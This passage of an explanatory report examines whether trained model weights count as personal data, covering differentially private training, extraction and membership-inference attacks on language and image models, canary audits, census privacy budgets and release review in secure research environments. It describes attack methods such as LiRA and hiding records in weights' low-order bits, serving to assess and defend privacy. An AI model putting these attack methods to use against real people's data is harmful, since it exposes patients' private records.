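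They also gave the model 200 short prompts asking for people's contact details, and two outputs matched information about real people. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence of memorisation, because common names and public formats can produce matches by chance.

### The price of private fine-tuning

Most hospitals can't train a billion-weight model from scratch, but a hospital could fine-tune a public model on its case notes using DP-SGD. This protects only the patients, because DP-SGD wasn't used in the public model's original training. The Google team warns that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security, because the public model may already have memorised personal data. The weights are personal data if they expose even one person, including someone who was never a patient.

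Private training from scratch doesn't protect data that a developer adds later, either. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned VaultGemma and three other small models on text that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They gave each model the text before an address or number and checked whether it produced that address or number. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma reproduced 45.8 per cent of the details that appeared 50 times, and Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 64.4 per cent of those that appeared ten times.

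With DP-SGD at ε = 5 per example, Noor and colleagues extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts across the four models. They also extracted nothing at ε = 3 or 8. For details repeated 50 times, the formal limit at ε = 5 adds up to 250, which guarantees nothing. Private training can therefore protect people in practice beyond what the proof covers. But the attacks used only the models' text output, with one deterministic answer or ten random ones per detail, and someone with the weights could do more.

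Noise was essential to this result. With clipping alone, Gemma 3 1B revealed 83.3 per cent of the details repeated 50 times, more than the 61.7 per cent it revealed without clipping. Noise also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma 2 2B fell from 86.5 to 73.8 per cent correct, and Llama from 78.8 to 47.4 per cent. VaultGemma fell from 54.1 to 32.4 per cent, no better than guessing among the three answers.

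Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned the six-billion-weight model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, some about AI products created after its original training data were collected. They had it write articles on these topics and used software to check each claim. Before fine-tuning, 32.9 per cent of the claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7 per cent, but private fine-tuning gave 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. At ε = 8 the model had apparently learned nothing useful about the new products.

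Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spreads the model's probabilities over more possible next words, including wrong ones, so the model gives false details instead of leaving details out. They also found that a privately trained model learns a fact only after it occurs several times in the training data. This protects the man with Fabry disease as intended, but it also means that a doctor who wants help with the disease may get false information, because the model has learned little about it.

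### The 2020 US Census

The US Census Bureau had to balance the same interests when it applied differential privacy to the 2020 Census. For the tables that states use to redraw electoral districts, it chose an ε of 19.61, made up of 17.14 for tables about people and 2.47 for tables about housing. At 17.14, the odds can rise by a factor of about 28 million, so someone who began with a one-in-a-million suspicion could in theory become 97 per cent sure. The Bureau divided the total among many statistics and geographic levels, so a single table reveals much less. But according to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), the protection that such high values actually provide is "harder to know".

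Users of census data had the opposite complaint. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* reports that analysts found serious distortions in trial data for small areas and for race and ethnicity. In April 2021 the Bureau published new trial files with ε values of 4.5 and 12.2. It also set an accuracy target for areas with at least 500 people, where the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within 5 percentage points of the census figure at least 95 per cent of the time. The Bureau increased ε to meet this target, so the value reflects the accuracy needed for redistricting more than the risk a resident should bear.

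The Bureau also left some figures outside the guarantee. It published exact state populations and, for every block, the exact numbers of housing units and occupied group quarters such as prisons and nursing homes, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021) explains. It stopped publishing exact populations for blocks, which average about 49 residents when occupied, because those counts had been key to reconstructing earlier censuses.

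VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to a sequence, while the Census Bureau's 17.14 applies to a person, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean stricter protection for a person. Someone whose details fill nine VaultGemma sequences has a worst-case ε of 18.

### Audits with planted records

A proof gives a maximum for the leakage, assuming that nobody made a mistake in the mathematics or the code. Auditors can measure a minimum by planting canaries in the training data and running a membership attack on them. If δ is negligible, the attack's error rates imply:

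ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate)

An attack with a true positive rate of 1 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent implies an ε of at least 2.3. If auditors had measured both rates reliably, a developer's claim of ε = 1 would be wrong.

Measuring the rates this way can require hundreds of training runs. Steinke and colleagues showed how to audit with one:

1. Prepare many canaries and toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
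2. Train the model once.
3. Score every canary by how much it looks like a training record.
4. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and abstain on the rest.
5. Compare the share of correct guesses with the most that the claimed ε allows, which is e^ε / (e^ε + 1) on average.

At ε = 2 the auditor's maximum expected accuracy is 88 per cent, so out of 200 guesses, the auditor should get no more than about 176 right on average. If the auditor got 190 right, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the developer should look for an error.

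One-run audits usually measure much less leakage than the proof allows. Steinke and colleagues measured an ε of at least 1.8 on an image classifier with a proven limit of 4, using the weights from every training step. With a proven limit of 8, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports an ε of 0.15 for random canaries and 0.39 for canaries designed to be easy to detect. An ε of 0.15 would let an auditor guess correctly whether an example was used in training at most 54 per cent of the time, while an ε of 8 would allow a correct guess almost every time.

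Some of this gap may arise because the usual proof exaggerates the danger by assuming an attacker who sees the model after every training step, while the hospital would publish only the final version. But the auditing method also accounts for part of it. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the one-run method underestimates ε even for the simple process of adding bell-curve noise to a number. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) tries to get more information from a single run by proving that the canaries' scores approximately follow a bell curve. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers using stronger methods and well-chosen canaries have come within 30 per cent of the proven limit, in some cases using only the final model. A developer who picks ε = 8 assuming that the true value is much lower may therefore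 be wrong.

Modi and colleagues also show how a developer can lower measured leakage without changing the proven bound. They added a filter to DP-SGD that removes outlying records during training. Audits then measured almost no leakage, and the measurement stayed below the proven bound even with canaries designed to get past the filter. Modi and colleagues accept that either their method leaks less than the proof allows or current audits miss some leakage. An audit that relies on conspicuous canaries will find little once a filter has removed them, so its result is weaker evidence about patients whose records look ordinary.

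The choice of canaries matters for language models too. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write canaries, at a setting that produces unusual but mostly coherent text. A model memorises these more easily during fine-tuning than strings of random tokens, and they look more like real people's data. Mitchell and colleagues advise planting them in the training run for the model that the developer will release, so that the audit applies to that model and not to a copy. A hospital could plant letters about invented patients, some appearing in one letter and others in 11, to measure how well a per-letter guarantee protects people with several letters.

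### A formal test for singling out

Recital 26 of the GDPR names singling out as one way to identify a person but doesn't define the term. Cohen and Nissim (2019) define it mathematically in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*. An attacker studies a release and writes a description, which succeeds if it fits exactly one person in the original data. The description is checked against the original data, so the definition covers any kind of release, including model weights, which have no rows to isolate.

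An attacker can succeed without looking at the release. In a dataset of 365 random people, the description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one of them with a probability of:

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 0.37

Cohen and Nissim therefore count an attack only if it succeeds much more often than would be expected by chance for such a specific description. A lucky guess would almost never produce "has Fabry disease, works on the ferries and came in with kidney failure on 3 March".

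Under this definition, k-anonymity fails. Suppose the hospital publishes a file in which every patient shares age group, postcode and diagnosis with at least ten others. The file gives the attacker a precise description that fits 11 patients. The attacker then adds a condition that each of them has about a 1 in 11 chance of meeting, such as a birthday on one of 33 chosen days. The longer description fits exactly one patient with a probability of about (10/11)^10, or 39 per cent, whereas an equally narrow description chosen without the file would almost never do so.

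Differential privacy prevents singling-out attacks, in which an attacker finds a description that fits one person in the data but hardly anyone in the wider population. These attacks require a release that reflects particular records too closely, and the added noise rules this out. In 2014, the EDPB's predecessor concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, but it was less sure about differential privacy.

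An authority might not accept that the attack on k-anonymity identifies anyone, because the attacker is wrong six times out of ten and can't tell which guesses are wrong, much as in the EDPB's salary example. Cohen and Nissim treat protection against singling out as necessary for anonymity but perhaps not sufficient. They also show that exact counts can each pass their test but together expose someone. Their theorem about differential privacy describes what happens as datasets grow, so it doesn't give a value of ε at which weights trained on 5,000 patients become anonymous.

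### No official value for epsilon

The EDPB's draft guidelines don't mention differential privacy, although several organisations had raised it in a 2025 consultation on pseudonymisation. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set values for its parameters. They asked the EDPB under what conditions a differential privacy guarantee could show that a release meets the No Inference criterion.

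*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US agency NIST, is the most detailed official guidance on judging how much protection a guarantee gives. It arranges the points to check and the possible hazards in a "differential privacy pyramid", according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted guidelines for evaluating differential privacy*. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. If such a vendor offered the hospital ε = 8 per letter, the promise would be false, since an attacker could go from 1 to 97 per cent certainty about a patient with only one letter. With ε = 2 per patient, the same attacker could reach only 7 per cent, and the hospital would have to persuade an authority that this belief is not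 "significantly different" under the EDPB's comparison.

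## Release reviews in secure research environments

Researchers who train models on health or administrative records often work in a secure research environment, also known as a trusted research environment or safe haven. Approved users can analyse the records there but cannot copy anything out themselves, and staff review every output before it leaves. The records usually carry codes instead of names. When a researcher asks to export a trained model, staff must decide whether its weights could reveal information about people in the records, but most of their rules were written for tables.

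In the EU, a release review can also be a decision about anonymity. Brännvall and colleagues point out that under the European Health Data Space, a public body must check each download request so that only non-personal data leaves the environment.

### Why reviewers cannot read weights like a table

A reviewer can scan a table for cells with too few people. Regression coefficients need even less scrutiny, and statisticians class them as "safe statistics" because, in practice, nobody can read a person's record from them. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* why a machine learning model looks like a safe statistic at first. Its parameters summarise many records, and adding one person changes every parameter.

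A reviewer can read the handful of coefficients in a regression, but a neural network may have millions of weights in a binary file. With so many weights, some may have adapted to a single unusual patient. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) warned that reviewers who find nothing suspicious in such a file have learned almost nothing about its safety.

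A dishonest researcher could also hide records in the weights by overwriting the last binary digit of each one, which hardly affects the model's predictions. In a model with one billion weights, these digits could hold 125 megabytes. The hospital's 5,000 patient summaries, at 2,000 characters each, take up only 10 megabytes. Ritchie and colleagues consider this risk negligible for ordinary statistics, which offer little reward for the effort. They take it more seriously for models, because a whole scan or genome may be worth stealing.

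Reviewers also lack an agreed definition of disclosure for models. For example, an attacker might reconstruct a scan of a rare tumour that is too blurred to match the original, but the patient's doctors may still recognise it.

### The GRAIMATTER recommendations

The British project GRAIMATTER, funded by the DARE UK programme, aimed to give reviewers a procedure for checking trained models. Members of its team had interviewed staff at 14 British and six foreign environments and found no mature process for this at any of them. The project's main output was *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022). The team found no known data breach from a trained model and attributed this to the field being new.

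They distinguish between making the weights safe to release and keeping them behind a service that limits queries. If the weights are to leave, staff should:

1. set aside some patients' records before the project starts and never show them to the researchers;
2. obtain the model in an open format, with the training code and a description of its inputs;
3. run the model on the set-aside records, since much worse results than the researchers reported suggest overfitting;
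4. compare the size of the model file with the size of the training data;
5. read the code for signs that it stores data in the model;
6. attack the model, using the training records and the set-aside ones, and look beyond the average result.

When the hospital sets aside a patient's records, it has to set aside all of them. If the man with Fabry disease has 20 letters and the hospital sets aside only two, the researchers will still train on the other 18, so he can't serve as a comparison.

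If researchers train 50 models with differential privacy and export the one that performs best, the privacy guarantee no longer holds, because their choice depends on the patients' data. Under DARE UK's recommendations, staff should therefore choose the random seed, the number that determines the noise, without knowing how well the resulting model performs.

The recommendations leave each environment and the organisation responsible for the data to decide how successful an attack must be before staff refuse a release. Staff in two environments could therefore run the same attack on the same model and reach opposite decisions.

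### Models that carry patient records

Some models fail the review without any attack testing because they contain training records. These include nearest-neighbour classifiers, support vector machines and Gaussian processes, the last of which predict by comparing a new patient with earlier ones. Under DARE UK's recommendations, researchers may not export these models in their standard form. Instead, they can train on grouped data or privately generated synthetic data, use a differentially private version, or offer the model as a query service. One differentially private version of the nearest-neighbour method counts the patients within a fixed distance instead of looking up the closest ones. Grouped data, synthetic data and differential privacy can make predictions less accurate, whereas a query service can keep the original model.

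Even a harmless model can come in a file that contains patient data. The standard regression function in the statistical language R, `glm()`, saves the training data along with the coefficients by default. Ritchie and colleagues show a file from a simple regression on four observations, and it contains all four. A researcher who exports such a file may not know that it contains more than the coefficients.

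Comparing file sizes catches this kind of accident, because a model file should normally be far smaller than its training data. The check is less useful for large neural networks. At two bytes per weight, the hospital's billion-weight model is 2 gigabytes, 200 times the size of the patient summaries, so reviewers cannot tell from its size whether it contains them.

### What SACRO-ML checks

A follow-up project, SACRO, built software that checks tables, plots and statistical models. The software is meant to assist human reviewers rather than replace them, according to *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022). *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, the companion software for machine learning, which works in three stages.

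Before training, SACRO-ML compares the type of model and its settings with limits that the research environment has chosen. A decision tree, for example, sorts patients into groups, called leaves, using a series of questions. One widely used software package allows a leaf to contain a single patient by default. If a man with Fabry disease is alone in his leaf, the tree's prediction for him is his actual outcome. An environment can require more patients per leaf, and SACRO-ML warns researchers who choose fewer than the required number. It also uses differentially private training where a suitable version exists.

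After training, the model is tested by attacking it. One attack, LiRA, compares the model with others trained with and without a particular record to infer whether that record was in the training data. Another assumes that the attacker already knows which records were used in training and can study how the model responds to them. Smith and colleagues regard this as a worst case, but the attacker sees only the model's outputs, so an attack that uses the weights could reveal more.

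A third attack tries to fill in a missing fact. The attacker has a patient's record without, say, the smoking status, tries every possible value and picks the one that makes the model most confident. If no value stands out, the attacker abstains. Because general patterns also allow some correct guesses, the software compares two groups:

risk ratio = share of training patients guessed correctly / share of other patients guessed correctly

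The ratio divides the attack's success rate on training patients by its success rate on other patients, and anything above 1 counts as leakage. If the attack is right about 12 per cent of training patients and 8 per cent of others, the ratio is 1.5. Because the ratio is based on averages, exposing a single patient may barely change it. If the attack is right about 400 of 5,000 patients in each group and then exposes one more training patient, the ratio rises only to 1.0025, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.

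When the researcher requests a release, SACRO-ML saves the model and writes a report for the reviewer. It also detects changes made after training, such as when a researcher trains a decision tree with one patient per leaf and then changes the recorded setting to ten without retraining.

The software's ready-made checks cover decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. They are of limited help with the hospital's language model because LiRA would require training dozens of similar models. DARE UK's *Research Exemplars* describes TransPECT, a project that is working with DataLoch, a secure environment in south-east Scotland, to develop methods for language models trained on sensitive text.

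In France, CNIL is developing its audit library, PANAME, with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital expertise centre PEReN and a research project led by the institute Inria. In June 2025 the partners gave themselves 18 months, until the end of 2026, to build it. They plan to make at least part of it open source. A shared library would let a developer and a regulator run the same tests, though they could still disagree about what result is good enough.

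The newest British framework, *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026), sets out 28 recommendations across six project phases, from design to release, and assigns each to a responsible person, such as the researcher or the operator of the environment. It also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do. The tiers are a sensible way to decide where to focus testing, but a low tier doesn't make weights anonymous. The EDPB distrusts claims that nobody would want to attack a model, and a harmless fact about an identifiable person is still personal data.

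### How well cheap indicators predict leakage

Attacks such as LiRA require a lot of computation, so reviewers want to know which models to test with them. The most familiar indicator is overfitting, which they can measure as the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data.

Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, tested this on decision trees and on two methods that combine many trees, random forests and XGBoost. They used six datasets, most of them medical, and more than 73,000 combinations of model, dataset and settings. For XGBoost, the rank correlation between the gap and the success of LiRA averaged 0.80, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order and 0 means no relationship. Accuracy on new data had a correlation of only 0.27 with the attack's success, so a safer model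 is not necessarily less accurate.

They also looked for warning signs that can be checked without training a model. From the results on 1,776 intensive care patients, they derived simple rules to predict which settings would be among the riskiest fifth. Typical examples were trees with many successive splits and few patients per leaf. On the other five datasets, the rules were right 91 to 95 per cent of the time on average, depending on the type of model. These figures are high partly because only a fifth of settings counted as risky, so calling every setting low-risk would be right 80 per cent of the time. Still, avoiding the flagged settings usually reduced performance only slightly. For random forests on one dataset, it lowered the best model's AUC by 0.005 and the attack's by 0.13.

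The rules only rank settings against each other. On a dataset where every model leaks, the safest four-fifths would still be unsafe.

Preen and Smith applied three checks adapted from disclosure control to trained models: degrees of freedom, the number of patients who receive the same prediction, and whether the model rules out any outcome for some patients. Models that failed these checks nearly always leaked in the attacks, but many models that passed leaked too. Preen and Smith also compared the 0.1 per cent of records that LiRA ranked most likely to be training records with the 0.1 per cent it ranked least likely. Among models that passed the checks, the difference between these groups was statistically significant in more than 55 per cent of cases. The checks are therefore useful for deciding which models to refuse, but passing them is weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

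The attack results were uncertain. When Preen and Smith instead used true positive rates at two low false positive rates, only 451 and 97 of the roughly 73,600 results were significant. At their 95 per cent confidence level, chance alone could produce up to about 3,680 significant results. Small datasets probably explain much of this. With 500 comparison records, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent amounts to half a false positive, which is too few to measure the rate reliably.

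For neural networks, an even cheaper indicator needs only the weights. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, trained 44 small networks on a set of images and 44 on a table of numbers. They then calculated several measures from each network's singular values, which describe how strongly a layer responds to different patterns in its input. One of these measures is the stable rank:

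stable rank = sum of the squared singular values / largest squared singular value

A layer with singular values 4, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 24/16, or 1.5. If all three values were 4, the stable rank would be 3. A higher stable rank means the layer spreads its response over more patterns, which may leave it more room to memorise details. Another measure, the log alpha-norm, combines the size of the singular values with how quickly they tail off.

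| Rank correlation | Images | Table of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank and the attack's AUC | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Performance gap and the attack's AUC | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Log alpha-norm and true positives at a 0.1% false positive rate | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Performance gap and true positives at a 0.1% false positive rate | 0.04 | −0.34 |

Stable rank predicted the attack's overall success better than the performance gap did. But larger layers naturally have a higher stable rank, so stable rank may mostly reflect the size of the network. At low false positive rates, the performance gap had almost no relationship with the attack's success on the image data, and on the tabular data, networks with a larger gap tended to be less exposed.

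Combining the best indicators explained 82 and 62 per cent of the variation in AUC on the two datasets, but only 19 and 16 per cent of the variation in true positives at the low false positive rate. The indicators are therefore weaker on the measure that matters more for anonymity, since AUC is an average and hardly changes when an attacker can confidently identify a few patients. Preen and Smith caution that they tested only simple networks and did not check their formulas on new models. These results do not yet justify using the indicators to clear a language model trained on case notes.

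### Could documentation be enough?

Findata, the Finnish authority that gives researchers access to health and social data, relies considerably on documentation. Before a model can leave a secure environment, applicants complete a questionnaire about how they built it and what they will use it for. According to Brännvall and colleagues, attack testing is the subject of one question among many. They ask whether documentation alone could ever show that a model is anonymous, giving the example of a hospital with a strongly regularised logistic regression.

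Suppose the hospital fits such a model to its 5,000 patients to predict who will be readmitted within a month. The model has eight coefficients, including a constant. It multiplies each of a patient's values by a coefficient, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability:

probability of readmission = 1 / (1 + e^−score)

Regularisation means that training penalises large coefficients. The hospital chooses the coefficients that minimise:

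total loss + (penalty / 2) × sum of the squared coefficients

The penalty limits how much any one patient can matter. The limit depends on the length of the patient's list of values, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the hospital scales the values so that no list is longer than 2, and sets the penalty to 100, then removing one patient changes the coefficients by at most:

length of the patient's values / penalty = 2 / 100 = 0.02

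No patient's score can then change by more than 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, however unusual the patient is. The probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the score, so no prediction can move by more than one percentage point. There are 4,992 degrees of freedom, and the model performs almost equally well on training and test data, so the hospital seems to have an excellent case.

But suppose one of the eight values records whether a patient has Fabry disease, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and only one patient has it. The formula for his coefficient is then:

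Fabry coefficient = (1 if he was readmitted, otherwise 0, minus his predicted probability) / penalty

When the model gives him a readmission probability of about 40 per cent, the coefficient is 0.006 if he was readmitted and −0.004 if he wasn't, so his neighbour can tell which from the sign alone. The penalty made his effect on the predictions tiny but didn't hide his outcome, and none of the hospital's indicators would reveal the problem. CNIL requires a provider to consider attacks like this one, which use the coefficients directly, as well as attacks that query the model.

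The hospital can fix this by combining Fabry disease with more common disorders. Its documentation should state how many patients each coefficient is based on and confirm that the file contains only the coefficients, since `glm()` would have added the patients' data. An attacker who had every other patient's record could still fit the regression with and without the man's record and see which version matches the released model, because the training involves no randomness. But hardly anyone could obtain the other 4,999 medical records, and someone who did would have little need for the model.

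With these additions, documentation could reasonably be enough for a regression this small. But the hospital would gain little by relying on it alone, because an ordinary laptop can fit a hundred reference models for a test attack in minutes. Documentation would save the most work for a large language model, where attacks take far more computing, but nothing comparable limits one patient's influence on such a model unless the developer trained it with differential privacy.

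### Approvals and refusals

Some environments avoid the decision by refusing to release any AI model. UK LLC, which links data from British long-term population studies, lets researchers bring AI models in but not take them out "under any circumstances". Its policy, last changed in December 2025, applies to every type of AI model and every intended use, because weights might contain participants' data. The policy distinguishes AI models from traditional predictive models, so UK LLC might still release the eight-coefficient regression as an ordinary statistical result.

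Vivli, a platform for sharing clinical trial data, allows users to export only traditional models, such as lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero. A rule based on model type is quick to apply, but it doesn't show that a particular model is safe. The hospital's regression is also a traditional model, and its Fabry coefficient revealed whether the man was readmitted.

A compromise is to keep most models inside the secure environment and test any that researchers still need to release. For these, DARE UK's *AI Risk Report* says that researchers should apply privacy-preserving techniques and that the environment's operators should rigorously evaluate those techniques.

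The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC) runs a secure environment and considers each release request individually. According to HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, researchers complete a form about the model and report its performance and file size. A specialist with full access to the model then attacks it under worst-case assumptions and writes a report. HIC reserves the right to refuse, but its guidance gives no pass mark and describes no individual decisions, so researchers cannot tell from it how much leakage would lead to a refusal. The GRAIMATTER paper includes an invented scenario in which reviewers block a hospital's survival model because it contains patient records.

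## What a failed attack can show

Suppose the hospital attacks its own model before publishing it and recovers nothing about any patient. Brännvall and colleagues argue that this would not establish that the weights are anonymous, because an attack can fail when the model leaks little, but also when the attack is weak or the test covers too few records or reports only an average. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB likewise accepts a passed test only as evidence of resistance to the attacks it covered.

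Brännvall and colleagues want testers to treat a privacy test like any other measurement and report its detection limit, bias and uncertainty. The detection limit is the smallest leak that the test would reliably detect. Bias is systematic error, which arises, for example, if the tested patients are more typical than the patients most at risk. Uncertainty is the range of true values consistent with the result, and it shrinks as the hospital tests more patients or repeats the test.

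Other regulated fields already set standards for how sensitive a test must be. A European laboratory that checks drinking water must be able to measure a contaminant at 30 per cent of the legal limit or less. A screening method for drug residues in food-producing animals may pass at most 5 per cent of the samples that break the rules. NIST asks US agencies to document that they validated their privacy tests, but it does not explain how to do so.

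### Leaks that look like chance

Suppose a membership attack wrongly flags one record in 1,000, and the hospital runs it on 1,000 of its training patients. Even if the model has memorised nothing, the hospital should expect one flag. Chance alone produces three or more flags in 8 per cent of such tests, and four or more in 1.9 per cent. By convention, a result counts as more than chance if chance would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time, so the hospital needs at least four flags.

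Suppose the model exposes only one of these patients, the man with Fabry disease, and the attack always flags him. The hospital reaches four flags only if the attack also flags three others by chance, which happens 8 per cent of the time. With two exposed patients it reaches four flags 26 per cent of the time, and with three, 63 per cent. One exposed patient is enough to make the weights personal data, but the test would fail to detect that exposure 92 per cent of the time.

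A random sample of 1,000 patients may also happen to include few of the exposed ones. Brännvall and colleagues calculate that about 0.67 per cent of all patients, or about 33 of the hospital's 5,000, must be exposed for the test to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the leak. This assumes that the attack identifies every exposed patient in the sample. If it identifies only half of them, the required share rises to 1.35 per cent, or about 67 patients. If it identifies one in ten, the share is 6.8 per cent, or 340 patients.

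A larger sample detects a smaller share of exposed patients, but not a smaller number, because the false alarms increase too. The table assumes the same false positive rate and an attack that catches every exposed patient:

| Patients tested | Flags needed | Exposed patients in the sample at the detection limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 7 (0.67%) |
| 10,000 | 16 | 13 (0.13%) |
| 100,000 | 118 | 36 (0.036%) |

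Reducing false positives helps more. If the attack never flags anyone wrongly, a single flag is conclusive, and a test of 1,000 patients has a detection limit of about three. The hospital must also estimate the false positive rate, which makes the test less sensitive. If the attack flags one of 1,000 comparison patients, the hospital needs seven flags among its training patients, rather than the four it would need if it knew the rate was one in 1,000.

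### What zero successes rule out

Some attacks produce almost no false alarms. If a model recites a patient's 16-digit insurance number, nobody will put this down to luck. Suppose a national health service trains a model on ten million patients, picks 1,000 of them at random and tries to extract each one's number. All 1,000 attempts fail. If the attack works on a share q of all patients, the probability of this result is (1 − q)^1,000. Setting that to 5 per cent gives:

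q = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

If the attack worked on more than 0.3 per cent of patients, the health service would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes. Statisticians call the 0.3 per cent figure a 95 per cent upper bound. Among ten million patients, it amounts to 30,000 people.

As a rule of thumb, the bound is three divided by the number of people tested. Testing 100,000 patients without a success would lower it to 0.003 per cent, or 300 people. No ordinary sample can lower it to one person. If only one patient were exposed, the health service would have to test 9.5 million of the ten million to have a 95 per cent chance of including that patient.

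The hospital can try the attack on all 5,000 patients, which removes the uncertainty that comes from sampling. If every attempt fails, the hospital will know that this attack, with these prompts, exposes nobody, but it still won't know whether a better attack would expose someone.

### Trying the test on a known leak

The detection limit depends on how many of the exposed patients the attack detects, and the hospital can measure this only when it knows how many were exposed. Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, show how to create a leak of known size. Their software, Anonymeter, measures how much a file of artificial records reveals about the real people whose records were used to make it. To validate the software, they copied a known share of the real records into an otherwise unrelated file and then attacked that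 file.

The measured risk was close to zero when the file contained no copies, and for most attacks it rose with the share of copies. However, Anonymeter detected the full leak only when the attacker already knew about 10 to 20 facts about each person. One attack, which tries to link two partial records of the same person, also failed on one dataset, where it measured a risk of at most 20 per cent even when a large share of the file consisted of copies. Without the validation, a user might have taken this low figure as evidence that the file was safe.

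Anonymeter subtracts the successes that general patterns can explain. It runs the same attack on people whose records played no part in producing the file, and calculates:

risk = (success rate on training records − success rate on other records) / (1 − success rate on other records)

If the attack is correct for 90 per cent of training records and 80 per cent of the others, the risk is 0.1 / 0.2, or 50 per cent. Anonymeter also compares each attack with random guessing. If the attack does no better, the software declares the result void rather than reporting a risk of zero. When Giomi and colleagues tried to single out people using artificial versions of Texas hospital records, generated with differential privacy, only 24 per cent of their risk estimates came from attacks that beat guessing.

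The hospital can do much the same with canaries, the planted records that auditors use to check differential privacy. It could add letters about invented patients to the training data and train a spare copy of the model for so long that it is sure to memorise them. If the attack can't find the invented patients in the spare copy, it is too weak to use. If it finds 90 per cent of them there and none in the model that the hospital plans to publish, its failure on the second model is evidence of protection. Faint leaks are harder to find, so the hospital should also test the attack on copies that it has overtrained only slightly.

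A validated attack may still do poorly on a different model. The GRAIMATTER team found many training settings that looked safe on one dataset and were highly unsafe on others. The tester's resources also matter. Brännvall and colleagues describe an attack on a fine-tuned language model that identified 18.9 per cent of training records, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, when its reference model was trained on data from the same source. With similar data from another source, it identified 4.9 per cent. In their own experiments on images, an attack identified 12.9 per cent of training records with 64 reference models. With eight, it identified 9.2 or 2.7 per cent, depending on how they estimated the spread of the scores. If a hospital reported only the 2.7 per cent, that figure would reflect its computing budget as much as its model.

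### The worst-protected records

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the same 50,000 images, to measure how often LiRA identifies each training image. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, LiRA identified 4 per cent of training images overall, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9 per cent of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. The record of the man with Fabry disease is similarly unusual in the hospital's data.

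They also invented an absurd privacy defence to show how averages hide such cases. Applied to the hospital, it would publish a single digit, 1 if the man's record was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't. This would completely expose him and no one else. An attack on all 5,000 patients would catch only one, or 0.02 per cent, so the defence would look excellent. Adding more patients would lower the figure further without protecting him any better.

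Few testers can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues propose planting canaries that resemble the most exposed records and reporting the attack's success on the canaries alone. Using 500 deliberately mislabelled images as canaries and 64 models, they came close to the success rate for the most exposed image. Using the 500 most exposed real images instead gave a rate of only 63 per cent, because exposure falls quickly after the first few.

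They then re-tested five training methods that people use, or might use, to protect training data without a formal guarantee. Depending on the method, the attack caught between two and more than 50 times as many canaries as ordinary images. The methods' ranking also changed. One method, which trains the final model only on artificial images, looked like one of the most private on average, but the attack caught 72.2 per cent of its mislabelled canaries, the second-worst result of the five. A hospital could likewise overestimate privacy if it trains on artificial patients because they look nothing like real ones.

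The canaries have to suit the training method. Mislabelled images were useless for testing methods that learn mostly without labels, so Aerni and colleagues used images from a different collection. Against another method, the attack caught 13.8 per cent of mislabelled images, but 52.7 per cent when the training data could also contain a duplicate of the image. A hospital that plants only one letter per invented patient would learn little about the risk to real patients whose letters went to several clinics.

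The attack also has to suit the defence and the way the model was trained. One defence replaces a model's confidence with random values and preserves only the order of its answers. Standard LiRA, which relies on confidence, identified 2.1 per cent of training images against this defence. An attack that ignored confidence, and checked only whether the model still recognised shifted and mirrored versions of an image, identified almost three times as many. For models that learn mostly without labels, an attack on the inner part of the network identified about three times as many training images as standard LiRA did from the final answers. Researchers have found little advantage in attacking the inner part of ordinary classifiers, but a hospital that publishes weights can't assume this holds for every kind of model.

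### One patient among thousands

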